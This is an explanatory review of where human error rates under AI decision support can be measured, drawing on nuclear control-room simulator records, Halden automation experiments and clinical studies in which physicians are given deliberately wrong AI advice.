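# Sources of empirical data for human error rates under AI decision support

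## What counts as a human error when an AI gives advice

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people could make in a system and estimating how likely each one is. Much of it was developed in nuclear power. A reactor risk study has to estimate the probability of each way the plant could fail, including failures that involve an operator misreading a gauge, leaving a valve shut, or waiting too long to start a pump. In training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), probabilistic risk assessment covers what hardware and the environment add to risk, and HRA covers what people add. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, cite estimates that human failure accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but warn that the label "human error" tends to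 hide deeper causes.

AI decision support changes the task of the person using it. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious spots, and a control-room operator sees a proposed diagnosis next to the alarms. The person still makes the decision, so a safety analyst modeling the system needs to know how often that decision will be wrong, especially when the software's advice is wrong.

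### Errors, opportunities and context

The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines an HEP based on data as the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of chances they had to make it. If operators misread a dial 3 times in 1,000 readings, the HEP for misreading it is 0.003.

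The numerator of an error rate depends on what counts as an error. Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the limits the system can tolerate, whether or not anything bad follows. For example, they call it a "no-cost error" when an operator spills coffee on the floor that could as easily have landed on the control panel. By the same rule, a doctor who accepts a wrong dose from a computer has erred even if the pharmacist later catches it.

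Many records lack the denominator needed to calculate an error probability. Incident reports, for example, list errors but don't count the times people did the same thing correctly, so the number of opportunities has to come from another source. The denominator also determines the unit. Swain and Guttmann stopped using the term "human error rate" because some readers assumed that a rate must be per hour. The error rates discussed here are all per decision.

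A human error probability (HEP) also depends on context. The HEP for reading a dial, for example, is different at four in the morning with six alarms sounding. Analysts in human reliability analysis (HRA) account for this with performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as training, time pressure or interface quality that raise or lower an HEP. An HEP without a described context is nearly useless to anyone else, because they can't tell whether their own operators resemble the ones counted.

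Swain and Guttmann use the term human error probability (HEP) for any estimate, including one based on judgement, but they rank actual counts as the most useful information. They usually give a range with each estimate. An entry of 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02) means a best estimate of 1 in 100, with about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside the range.

### Why advice splits the probability in two

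A single HEP for "radiologist with AI" mixes two quite different situations. The software may be right, in which case the radiologist only has to avoid changing a correct answer, or it may be wrong, and the radiologist has to notice the error.

HRA already has the right form for this. Swain and Guttmann define a conditional HEP as the probability of error on one task given failure, or success, on some other task. Their illustration is a technician who calibrates two gauges in succession, but the other task can just as well be the software's. Four quantities then describe the arrangement:

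- The advice failure rate, q, is the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. Silence counts as advice, so a tumour that the software fails to mark is a wrong-advice case.
- The wrong-advice error rate, a, is the probability that the person's final decision is wrong, given that the advice was wrong.
- The right-advice error rate, b, is the probability that the final decision is wrong, given that the advice was right.
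- The unaided error rate, u, is the probability that the same person would be wrong on the same kind of case with no advice at all.

The first three combine by ordinary probability:

overall error rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

The aid reduces error on average if this comes out below u.

Take some invented but plausible values. The advice is wrong in 5% of cases (q = 0.05), people go wrong on 40% of those (a = 0.40), they go wrong on 2% of the rest (b = 0.02), and without the aid they would be wrong 6% of the time (u = 0.06). The aided error rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039. Over 1,000 cases, and supposing for now that unaided people would do equally well on both kinds of case, the counts look like this:

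| | Cases | Wrong decisions with the aid | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 50 | 20 | 3 |
| Advice right | 950 | 19 | 57 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 39 | 60 |

So the aid prevents a net 21 errors, and a hospital or a plant would probably want it. But half of the remaining errors come from the 5% of cases with wrong advice, and in those cases people do far worse than they would alone.

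The "3" in the table may be too low, because cases the software gets wrong may well be hard for people too. If unaided readers would have got 15 of those 50 cases wrong, the bad advice added 5 errors, not 17. To measure how much harm wrong advice does, an analyst needs the unaided error rate on the cases where the advice is wrong, not just the average rate u.

Swain and Guttmann's concept of dependence helps interpret a and b. At one extreme, the person ignores the advice, so a equals b and the two tasks are independent. At the other, the person always copies the advice, so a is 1, b is 0, and the overall error rate is q. In the example, always copying would give an error rate of 0.05, which is lower than the unaided person's 0.06 but higher than the 0.039 achieved when the person checks the advice. The human check therefore reduces errors here, though it misses two in five wrong recommendations.

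An analyst who knows only the overall error rate of 0.039 can't predict how it will change if the software becomes less accurate, because very different teams can produce the same figure. A team with a = 0.78 and b = 0 has an overall error rate of 0.039, and so does a team that ignores the software and errs 3.9% of the time. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, the software is less accurate on its images, and q doubles to 0.10. The first team's error rate doubles to 0.078, which is worse than with no aid at all, while the second team's stays at 0.039. The rate for the team in the worked example rises to 0.058, barely better than unaided.

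Measuring *a* is also slow. Only the 50 cases with wrong advice, out of the 1,000, can be used to estimate it, and 20 errors in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.55. A more accurate AI makes *a* harder to measure, because one that gives wrong advice once in 200 cases provides only five usable cases per thousand.

### Omission and commission

Swain and Guttmann use an old distinction between failing to do something (an error of omission) and doing it incorrectly (an error of commission). They also count extraneous acts, steps out of sequence, and steps taken too early or too late as errors of commission. When an AI gives advice, both terms have a narrower meaning that depends on the cause of the error. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it, and a commission error is doing something wrong because the AI recommended it.

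Omission and commission errors both raise a, but people can make an omission error only where the software missed something real, and a commission error only where it recommended something wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong-advice cases are misses, of which people get 15 wrong, and 20 are false recommendations, of which they get 5 wrong. They make 20 wrong decisions in 50 cases, so a is 0.40, as before. Then the vendor makes the software more sensitive, and the 50 failures become 10 misses and 40 false recommendations. If people respond to each kind exactly as they did, they now make 5 + 10 = 15 wrong decisions, and a drops to 0.30. A published value of a is therefore hard to reuse unless it is reported with the proportions of misses and false recommendations.

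False recommendations are also easier to count than missed warnings, because they usually leave a message on a screen and a line in a log. When the AI fails to flag a problem, there is no such record, so somebody has to discover the missed tumour or failing pump another way before the case can be included in the denominator.

Some wrong decisions belong to neither kind. A clinician who dismisses a correct warning adds to b. One who recognizes that a recommendation is wrong but then picks a different wrong answer still adds to a, though that choice can hardly be attributed to the software.

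### Where analysts get their numbers today

When analysts have no error counts for a task, they usually estimate its human error probability (HEP) by starting from a standard value for that type of task and adjusting it for context factors, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) describe in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. These methods have no separate category for an AI adviser. An analyst could account for it under interface quality, task complexity, training, or even teamwork if the software comes to seem more like a colleague. But Skogstad, Boring and Hayes point out that the values for those factors were set with other systems in mind. If the field keeps its current style of method, they would prefer to add new task types and factors made for AI.

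A single multiplier also can't represent advice that moves a and b in opposite directions, because it moves the whole HEP up or down. A confident, well-explained recommendation may lower b, because people follow good advice more readily, and raise a, because they follow bad advice more readily too. There are hints of this trade-off in the literature on automation. In *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024) describe reviews in which automation that showed more of its workings improved trust and awareness, while too much trust led people to use it when they shouldn't. They also find that current HRA methods treat trust as a matter of organisational culture and teamwork and largely leave out trust in the machine.

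The value of *a* is also unlikely to stay constant as the software improves. Skogstad and colleagues expect people to rely more on better systems, check them less and lose skill, until an operator who is nominally in charge no longer takes part in the decision. If they are right, *a* rises as *q* falls, and a measurement of *a* from last year's software may be too low for this year's.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, questions whether AI calls for new methods, arguing that most modern HRA methods start from the human role, which matters more than how engineers implement the technology, and that AI may bring no failure modes beyond those that automation already brought. Bye could well be right about the kinds of error, but the argument doesn't establish how often they occur. An analyst can use a method from the 1990s to list "operator accepts a wrong diagnosis" and still have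 no estimate of its probability.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) estimates accident probabilities for a gas-liquid separator with automatic controls and a human operator. It uses "AI" mostly to mean conventional control, alarm and shutdown systems. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. The human error probabilities come from IDHEAS-DATA, a general database in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pools simulator and operating records, experiments and expert judgement. The machine's failure probabilities come from a handbook of offshore equipment reliability and from expert knowledge. The entry closest to wrong AI advice, "Model uncertainty", ranges from 0.0269 to 0.0563, the same range given for a failed network connection and for insufficient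 storage.

A quantity like *a* would have to appear in the tables that link the variables, and those tables rest on expert knowledge. In the one that Wen prints, noise alone gives an error probability of 0.021, heat alone gives 0.10, and noise and heat together give 1. The last figure does not follow from the first two; somebody judged that the combination makes error certain. The final accident probability ranges from about 8 in a million in the best case to 110 in a million in the worst. Wen seems right to concede that some inputs are human judgement and that ranges this imprecise are good only for comparing designs.

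The other model comes from *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, a 2026 conference paper by Jafarli and Al-Douri. It covers Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019 after flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Jafarli and Al-Douri present the work as a contribution on conflict between AI and human operators, but their Bayesian networks give probabilities only for the crew's failures. They leave the AI's failure modes and probabilities to future work. The software also acted directly on the stabiliser and gave no advice, so the case is at best related to decision support.

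For the task of holding the control column, their base probability of "incorrect operation" is 0.00029, which high stress and degraded attention raise to 0.0008. The inputs come from Levine's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, which credits the 0.00029 to SACADA, an NRC database of training exercises in nuclear plant simulators. The multipliers, 1.2 for high stress and 2.3 for degraded attention, come from another NRC method, and 0.00029 × 1.2 × 2.3 equals 0.0008. The figure for a pilot struggling with a diving airliner is therefore the figure for a reactor operator in training, scaled up for stress and inattention, with no term for the software being wrong.

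Levine built the model for nuclear plants, checked it against nuclear data, and marked which multipliers had no traceable origin. The weak step is applying its output to a cockpit. Analysts in human reliability analysis (HRA) routinely borrow estimates this way, and they still cite numbers from the Swain and Guttmann handbook. A generic estimate can serve as a prior, a starting distribution that later data correct, but it can't replace those data.

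A usable source has to record, for each case, what the AI advised or failed to flag, what the person finally decided, and what the right answer was, established independently of both the AI and the person. It has to include uneventful cases as well as failures, because an error rate can't be calculated from failures alone. It should describe the people and their working conditions, and give an unaided error rate on comparable cases, preferably including ones the software got wrong. It also needs enough wrong-advice cases to estimate a reliably. At q = 0.05, only about one in twenty recorded decisions is such a case.

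## Error records from reactor control room simulators

Nuclear operators train in full-scope simulators, which are working copies of a control room with a computer simulating the plant. The instructor picks the fault in advance, so reviewers can judge the crew's actions against a known fault. The recordings cover the steps the crew got right as well as the ones it got wrong, so reviewers can also calculate an error rate. The records seldom include cases where the crew received wrong advice.

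### From a training session to a human error probability

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) runs a data collection programme called HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction). Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) explain its method and give many of its counts in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*. KAERI gathered 165 records of regular training sessions from 2017 to 2019, all from digital control rooms of the APR-1400, a Korean pressurized-water reactor. The crews were working operators on simulators of their home plants. Each operator has four or five screens, and computerized systems manage the alarms and guide the crew through procedures.

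Take a steam generator tube rupture, in which radioactive water leaks from the reactor's cooling loop into the steam system. Versions of this accident made up 37 of the 165 runs. Getting from one of those runs to an HEP goes roughly like this:

1. Before the session, analysts choose the scenario and prepare templates for the information they want to collect.
2. They sort the crew's work into 22 task types. Checking whether a valve is closed is an indicator check, for example, while cooling the reactor by working the bypass valves is a "dynamic" manipulation, because the operator has to keep adjusting.
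3. Every time a task of a given type comes up, they count one opportunity.
4. At least two or three experts go through the video and audio, the history of pressures and water levels, the alarms, and the list of components the crew operated by hand. They mark any departure from procedure or accepted practice as a candidate error.
5. They keep a candidate as an "unsafe act" if it could have harmed plant safety, directly or indirectly. Other experts cross-check the entries.
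6. They divide the unsafe acts by the opportunities.

For indicator checks, the last step is 19 / 9,572, or about 0.0020.

The fifth step requires the most judgement, since two experts can watch the same deviation and disagree about whether it could have harmed the plant. The labels "omission" and "commission" also need careful reading, because HuREX analysts use them in the older sense, in which an omission is any skipped action, whatever its cause.

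These rates also include errors that crews later corrected. In the digital control rooms, operators or their colleagues corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information, but only 10 of 77 errors in carrying out actions. Since a and b refer to the final decision, an analyst should multiply the HEP by the share of errors that nobody corrected. For indicator checks, that gives 0.0020 × 12/27, or about 0.0009, if crews catch this kind of error as often as others in its category. For dynamic manipulation, the same adjustment lowers the HEP only from 0.052 to 0.045.

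### Thousands of readings, twelve diagnoses

The counts are very uneven across task types. These are some of the rows that Park and colleagues give for HuREX:

| Task type | Opportunities | Errors | Errors per opportunity | Control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an indicator | 9,572 | 19 | 0.0020 | Digital |
| Comparing parameters | 6,930 | 1 | 0.00014 | Digital |
| Simple on/off control | 2,762 | 37 | 0.013 | Digital |
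| Dynamic manipulation | 556 | 29 | 0.052 | Digital |
| Ordering a manipulation | 830 | 53 | 0.064 | Analog |
| Moving to another procedure step | 71 | 4 | 0.056 | Analog |
| Identifying overall plant status | 197 | 1 | 0.005 | Digital |
| Diagnosing | 12 | 0 | – | Digital |
| Predicting | 4 | 0 | – | Digital |

Information gathering accounts for about 71% of the opportunities in the full table. Diagnosis, prediction and identifying plant status together account for less than 1%. This is probably because written procedures break much of the diagnosis into small steps, so crews rarely have to work out as a group what has happened.

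AI advice would mostly support those rare tasks. A machine learning model is more likely to propose which steam generator has failed, or to estimate whether power will return within two hours (Park and colleagues' example of a prediction task). Operators hardly need one to tell whether a valve is closed. Zero errors in 12 diagnoses is weak evidence of a low error rate. If crews misdiagnosed one case in ten, they would still get 12 in a row right 28% of the time.

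Park and colleagues also used the counts in a Bayesian calculation with an uninformative prior. The mean error probability was 0.038 for diagnosis, with an upper bound of 0.145, and 0.10 for prediction, with an upper bound of 0.36. The prediction estimate is based on only four observations with no errors, so its mean reflects the choice of prior far more than the operators' performance.

For the six planning and instruction tasks, the table uses counts from older analog control rooms, which someone copying it could mistake for digital-room data. Park and colleagues substituted these counts because they were comparing HuREX with an experiment in which students and licensed operators used paper procedures. In the digital rooms, planning and instruction produced 146 errors, more than all other categories combined, but the matching opportunity counts are not given. An analyst therefore can't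 use these figures to calculate how often a crew with a computerized procedure system picks the wrong next step.

The denominator for manipulations that no procedure called for is also weaker than it looks. The table lists no errors in 31,962 opportunities, but that figure is the sum of the opportunities in every other row. This convention is reasonable, since an operator could in principle touch the wrong thing at any moment, but the figure is not a count of observed occasions when a crew was tempted to.

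In a model of AI advice, the HuREX rates are closest to b, the error rate when the advice is right, with a conventional procedure system in place of an AI. The digital rooms already had some decision support in their alarm and procedure systems, which presumably worked in most runs. In 11 of the tube rupture runs, instructors also made the procedure system fail. Those runs might give something like the unaided rate u, but the published table pools all 20 scenarios and does not report them separately. They also do not show how crews handle wrong advice, because the procedure system stopped working rather than directing the crew to the wrong step.

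### Records that trainers fill in, and exam results

The NRC's database of training sessions is SACADA, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application. Trainers use it to write the scenario, describe the conditions the crew will face, and, after the debriefing, record how the crew performed. Because this is part of the trainers' normal work, the database can grow without researchers watching every video. One released set held 25,784 data points.

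SACADA records are less consistent than HuREX records. In HuREX, several experts look for errors and check each other's entries, while a SACADA record depends on what one plant's training staff noticed and thought worth entering. A slip that an operator corrected within seconds could easily go unrecorded. The units also differ. A SACADA trainer grades a planned part of the scenario, which may involve dozens of the small checks that KAERI counts one at a time in HuREX. It therefore makes no sense to add SACADA's 25,784 data points to HuREX's 31,962 opportunities.

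The choice of unit can change an error rate a great deal. Jafarli and Al-Douri applied the SACADA rate of 0.00029 for "incorrect operation" to an airliner's crew. In HuREX, operators made 37 errors in 2,762 simple on/off controls, a rate of 0.013, about 46 times higher. But 34 of the 37 were omissions, and counting only the 3 errors of commission gives 0.0011, about four times the SACADA rate. An analyst who borrows the SACADA rate needs to find out whether "incorrect operation" includes failing to operate the control at all, because that determines which comparison is fair.

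An older review of requalification exams, which licensed operators must pass to keep working, found 45 failures in 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1%. Examiners consider critical tasks essential for safety, so each failure is more serious than a misread gauge in HuREX. Crews also prepare for these exams and know their licences depend on them. The 1.1% is therefore a decent estimate of how often well-prepared crews fail at important tasks while being graded, but it doesn't measure the effect of advice.

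### Experiments at Halden

Training records show what crews do in existing control rooms. Studying how a new kind of automation affects crews requires experiments, and much of that work in the nuclear field comes from Halden in Norway. The research reactor there shut down in 2018 after 60 years, according to *With reactor gone, Halden project lives on in human factors research* (Menser, 2023). *OECD NEA Halden HTO Project*, published by the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), presents the institute's current programme as a direct continuation of Halden's human factors research. IFE reports that its simulator laboratory, HAMMLAB, now has three full-scope simulators, which model a pressurized-water plant, a Swedish boiling-water plant, and a hypothetical plant with 12 small reactors. Professional crews operate them while researchers control the scenario from a gallery.

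The hypothesis most relevant to AI advice is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Under this hypothesis, more automation improves performance while the automation works (b falls) and worsens it when the automation fails (a rises). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize the supporting evidence from a meta-analysis of 18 studies, but concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings.

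In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four Halden simulator studies from 1998 to 2009. In the 2009 study, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators who had never seen automation run a whole plant stepped in when something failed. The researchers then searched for moments when a crew had lost track of the situation, using performance data, video, interviews, and a button that a process expert pressed during the run. They found 17 probable cases, but on closer analysis Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

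The 1998 study had a more basic problem with classifying its scenarios. A team of experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from logs of what the automatic devices had done. Depending on the formula, almost any classification was possible. Using "level of automation" as a performance-shaping factor with a fixed multiplier requires a reliable way to determine each scenario's level.

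Two experiments in 2002 tested automated procedures more directly. In one, on a French simulator, automating the procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. But most of the participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they were free to ignore the procedure system. The other used licensed crews in HAMMLAB, a full-scope simulator, with one manual condition and three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used it to test the lumberjack model. They found no effect on response time or task performance, and situation awareness improved slightly with more automation (p = 0.05). The crews' own ratings showed the opposite pattern, which fitted the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded against the model.

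Wickens and colleagues object, among other things, that the simulated failure was a plant valve that didn't close, rather than a fault in the procedure software. Because the software kept working, people would be expected to handle the stuck valve well. A fair test would have the software suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition.

This is decisive for estimating *a*, though its importance for the general theory is debatable. The 2002 experiment again measured *b*, what crews do when the plant is malfunctioning and the advice is sound.

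Wickens and colleagues also point out that each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference. Eight crews are too few to establish an error rate by themselves, though analysts have used Halden data to update handbook values. If all eight crews handled a situation correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

Later Halden work does make the automation fail. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) presents a taxonomy that Skraaning and Jamieson developed in 2023, partly in response to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In an "elementary" failure, the automation itself breaks, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power. In a "systemic" failure, the automation may work as designed but on bad sensor data, outside the conditions it was built for, or in a way that hides a failing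 component. The taxonomy also includes automation that "provides misleading support to operators". Wrong AI advice will often look like a systemic failure, because the software keeps running and displays no warning that its recommendation is wrong.

IFE set up a smaller laboratory, HAMMSAT, to study such cases. One operator at a time runs a single simulated small reactor. In the scenarios, automatic systems may work against each other, or keep pursuing their goal while the underlying process fails. IFE aims to measure how this affects operators and to test ways of helping them. Skraaning describes the design but gives no error counts. A second HAMMSAT experiment, on operators' responses to systemic automation failure, was on the programme of IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024).

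Of the Halden work, HAMMSAT comes closest to measuring a human error rate. But it tested operators alone, without a colleague who might have noticed a mistake, so a rate from it would probably be too high for a full crew.

Conference programmes now include work on AI support specifically. The May 2025 meeting had a talk from the reactor company Framatome on the challenges of a "Digital Plant Companion", an operating support system for nuclear plants. For October 2026, the draft programme of IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025) listed a paper by Kang and Koo of KAERI on using "deliberate cognitive friction" to reduce operators' overreliance on AI support in control rooms. It also listed a simulator study in which operators lost their overview displays. That design would also work well for studying AI support, since removing an aid from operators used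 to it shows how much they depended on it.

Regulators are also working on AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants worked through a use case for AI in real-time plant monitoring. The exercise can help them decide what to ask of a vendor, but it doesn't produce error rates.

### Automation levels at the NRC's test facility

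The NRC also runs its own simulator experiments at its Human Performance Test Facility. It started the programme partly because much of its guidance on control room design was based on data from other fields, such as aviation and defence. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and worked through simulated emergency procedures.

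Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it. In a comparison of the two, more automation sped up responses in some tasks but didn't reliably reduce workload. In some scenarios management by exception increased workload, particularly for simpler tasks. Trust ratings barely differed between the two arrangements, but people's prior trust in automation predicted how they interacted with it.

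The two arrangements would probably produce different values of a, even with identical software. Under consent, a wrong proposal does harm only if the operator approves it, whereas under exception it does harm if the operator is too slow to stop it or is busy with something else. An analyst shouldn't apply a value of a from one arrangement to the other without evidence.

The two studies by Watkins and colleagues don't supply that evidence, because neither varied whether the automation was right. Both varied the type of task. One also varied the level of automation, and the other varied the workload. The workload study measured task accuracy and how much people depended on the automation. But dependence is only harmful when the automation is wrong, so a high dependence score can't be converted into an error rate. The facility could run the missing comparison without much new equipment, and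 the programme already counts errors of commission among the data gaps it wants to fill.

### IDHEAS-DATA and the missing category

An analyst under time pressure is unlikely to go back to any of these experiments. They will more likely open IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC database that Wen used. The NRC released it as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025) in January 2025. In an earlier draft, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, describe how they sorted results from a large literature review into 27 tables:

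- Tables 1 to 3 hold base error probabilities for unfamiliar scenarios, for missing or unreliable information, and for complex tasks.
- Tables 4 to 20 cover conditions that raise or lower a base value, such as noise, staffing, training, fatigue and the design of the interface.
- The remaining tables cover the lowest error probabilities anyone has observed, combinations of conditions, the time people need, dependence between actions, recovery from errors, and the main drivers of past failures.

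None of the 27 tables is about automation, decision aids or advice, so evidence on a wrong recommendation could belong in several of them. Table 2 is the natural place to start, because wrong advice is a form of unreliable information. Table 9, on how transparent a system is to its users, and Table 10, on interfaces, are also candidates. Table 25, on dependence, comes closest to the structure of a.

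If an analyst classifies an AI adviser under interface design, it gets a single multiplier, which can't distinguish right advice from wrong. Classifying wrong advice as unreliable information is better because those cases get their own base probability. But that category also covers broken gauges, and there is little reason to think people catch a broken gauge as often as a fluent, plausible recommendation that is wrong.

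The numbers also go through several rounds of judgement before an analyst sees them. To turn the data into probabilities for the NRC's current analysis method, Xing and colleagues organize the data points, separate the effects of conditions that occurred together, estimate the lowest error probability, and then check and calibrate the result for reasonableness. Sources this mixed make some such process unavoidable, but a probability in the finished method can be several steps removed from any count of errors. The NRC followed the database in July 2025 with *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), which is useful, but verifying the existing entries can't add a category that the database lacks.

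### Crews that expect trouble and advice that works

Simulator rates for missed problems are probably too low, because crews in a simulator expect a fault and people who expect a fault are more likely to notice it. All 20 HuREX scenarios involve a fault or an emergency, and operators know this after years of training. On a real shift, every indication can be normal for hours or weeks. The bias could be worse for AI advice. An operator who has accepted 500 correct recommendations in a row is in a different state of mind from one who has just started an exercise, and a two-hour session can't reproduce that experience.

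The large denominators also overstate how much information the data contain. The 9,572 indicator checks come from 165 runs, about 58 checks per run, and a crew with a bad habit may repeat the same error many times. Park and colleagues treat every check as an independent trial, so their range for indicator checks, 0.0013 to 0.0029, understates the uncertainty. Each run offers at most one opportunity for diagnosis, so the number of crews directly limits the data on diagnosis errors.

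Analysts can partly allow for both of these familiar problems by widening the range or raising the estimate, but they can't correct in the same way for advice that was never wrong. A plant tests its procedures before crews train on them, and training is meant to teach operators to follow them. The plant would therefore see an instructor who made the procedure system recommend the wrong step as undermining the lesson. As a result, years of records can contain almost no cases from which to estimate a.

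Simulator instructors can script a wrong diagnosis on a screen just as they can script a stuck valve. Suppose KAERI had put one wrong recommendation into each of its 37 tube rupture runs, and 15 of the crews had followed it. The estimate of a would then be about 0.41, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.26 to 0.57. The interval is still wide, but the estimate would come from trained operators in a realistic control room. The study would need 37 different crews, because a crew that has been fooled once will probably check the next recommendation more carefully.

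## Experiments that give people wrong advice on purpose

Training sessions contain little wrong advice, but researchers can include as much as they need in an experiment. They choose cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how often people end up wrong. No other source measures *a* so directly. If half of the advice is wrong, researchers can use half of the decisions to estimate *a*. They can also choose how many of the planted errors are misses and how many are false recommendations, which lets them estimate *a* for each kind.

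### Before or after a first answer

In the simpler of the two main designs, one group sees the advice together with the case, and a comparison group sees only the case. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an example from Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Twenty-two physicians read 16 written cases based on real patients, and half of the physicians also got an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list lacked the right diagnosis in 8 of the 16 cases.

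This layout gives all three rates. The assisted physicians' error rate on the 8 cases with bad lists is a, and their error rate on the 8 cases with good lists is b. An analyst can calculate u from the unassisted physicians' errors on each set of cases separately, and so compare a with the unaided error rate on the same cases. The sample is small, since 11 physicians and 8 cases make only 88 decisions with wrong advice.

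In the other design, each person first answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise. The first answers give u and the final answers give a and b. Because the same person answers twice, researchers can also count switches. On the cases with wrong advice, let w be the share of first answers that are wrong, s the share of right first answers that people change to wrong ones, and c the share of wrong first answers that they correct anyway. Then

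a = (1 − w)·s + w·(1 − c)

If w is 0.20, s is 0.30 and c is 0.10, then a is 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. The switch rate s is lower than a here because it excludes people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

Asking for a first answer probably also changes how people treat the advice. They can compare it with the answer they have already worked out, and they may not like to back down, both of which should lower a. The second look also lets people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice, which researchers can only measure with a group that reconsiders without advice. An analyst should therefore take a from the design that matches the software, which is the first design for a tool that shows its recommendation as soon as the case opens.

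*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial in which Everett and colleagues tested AI as both the first and the second opinion. Diagnostic performance was better than with conventional resources in both orders. But average performance doesn't show which order leads people to accept more wrong opinions.

### The first experiments, with students and pilots

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues did much to establish this kind of experiment in the 1990s. They had students perform a simulated flight task, some with gauges alone and others with gauges and a computer that monitored them and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or recommended something the gauges contradicted. Students with the computer missed events it failed to flag, while students without it tended to catch them. Students with the computer also followed its false recommendations,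 even though their gauges were valid.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes a later experiment that gave professional pilots a false engine alert in a cockpit simulation. Pilots who had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert did so anyway.

That result rules out estimating a by simply asking people what they would do. Trust ratings are not much better. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

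### Biased predictions and misread heart traces

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the clinical experiments, a survey of hospital clinicians in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part between April 2022 and January 2023. For each written case of acute respiratory failure, they decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the nine cases came without AI output and served as a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Six others came with a prediction from either a standard AI model or one that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

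Baseline accuracy was 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The baseline error rate, u, was therefore about 0.27, and clinicians shown biased predictions without explanations had an error rate of about 0.38. Jabbour and colleagues pooled the three diseases when they scored accuracy, so the error rate for any one disease may be quite different.

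The gains and losses also give a rough break-even point. Without explanations, the aid would help on average as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased, since 0.80 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.20 × 11.3. With explanations, the limit rises to about a third. Much of that increase comes from explanations making good predictions more useful, since they did little to protect clinicians from bad ones.

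Older experiments used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that most ECG machines also interpret automatically. In one that Stein cites, residents' error rate rose from 43% to 52% when the computer's reading was wrong. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) also measured a substantial drop in accuracy when participants were shown a single incorrect diagnosis. Their confidence correlated poorly with their accuracy, so a hospital could not rely on low confidence to identify the readings that need a second look.

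*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) shows that the measured effect of wrong advice can depend on which decision is scored. The wrong computer reading had no effect on how residents interpreted the ECG itself, but 30% of the residents who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. A researcher who scored only the interpretation would have concluded that the wrong reading was harmless, but the treatment decision is what matters for a risk model. The experiment used a single ECG, so the 30% figure could be far off for another case.

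### Language models that advise physicians

Training in AI use is a common proposal for reducing this kind of error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

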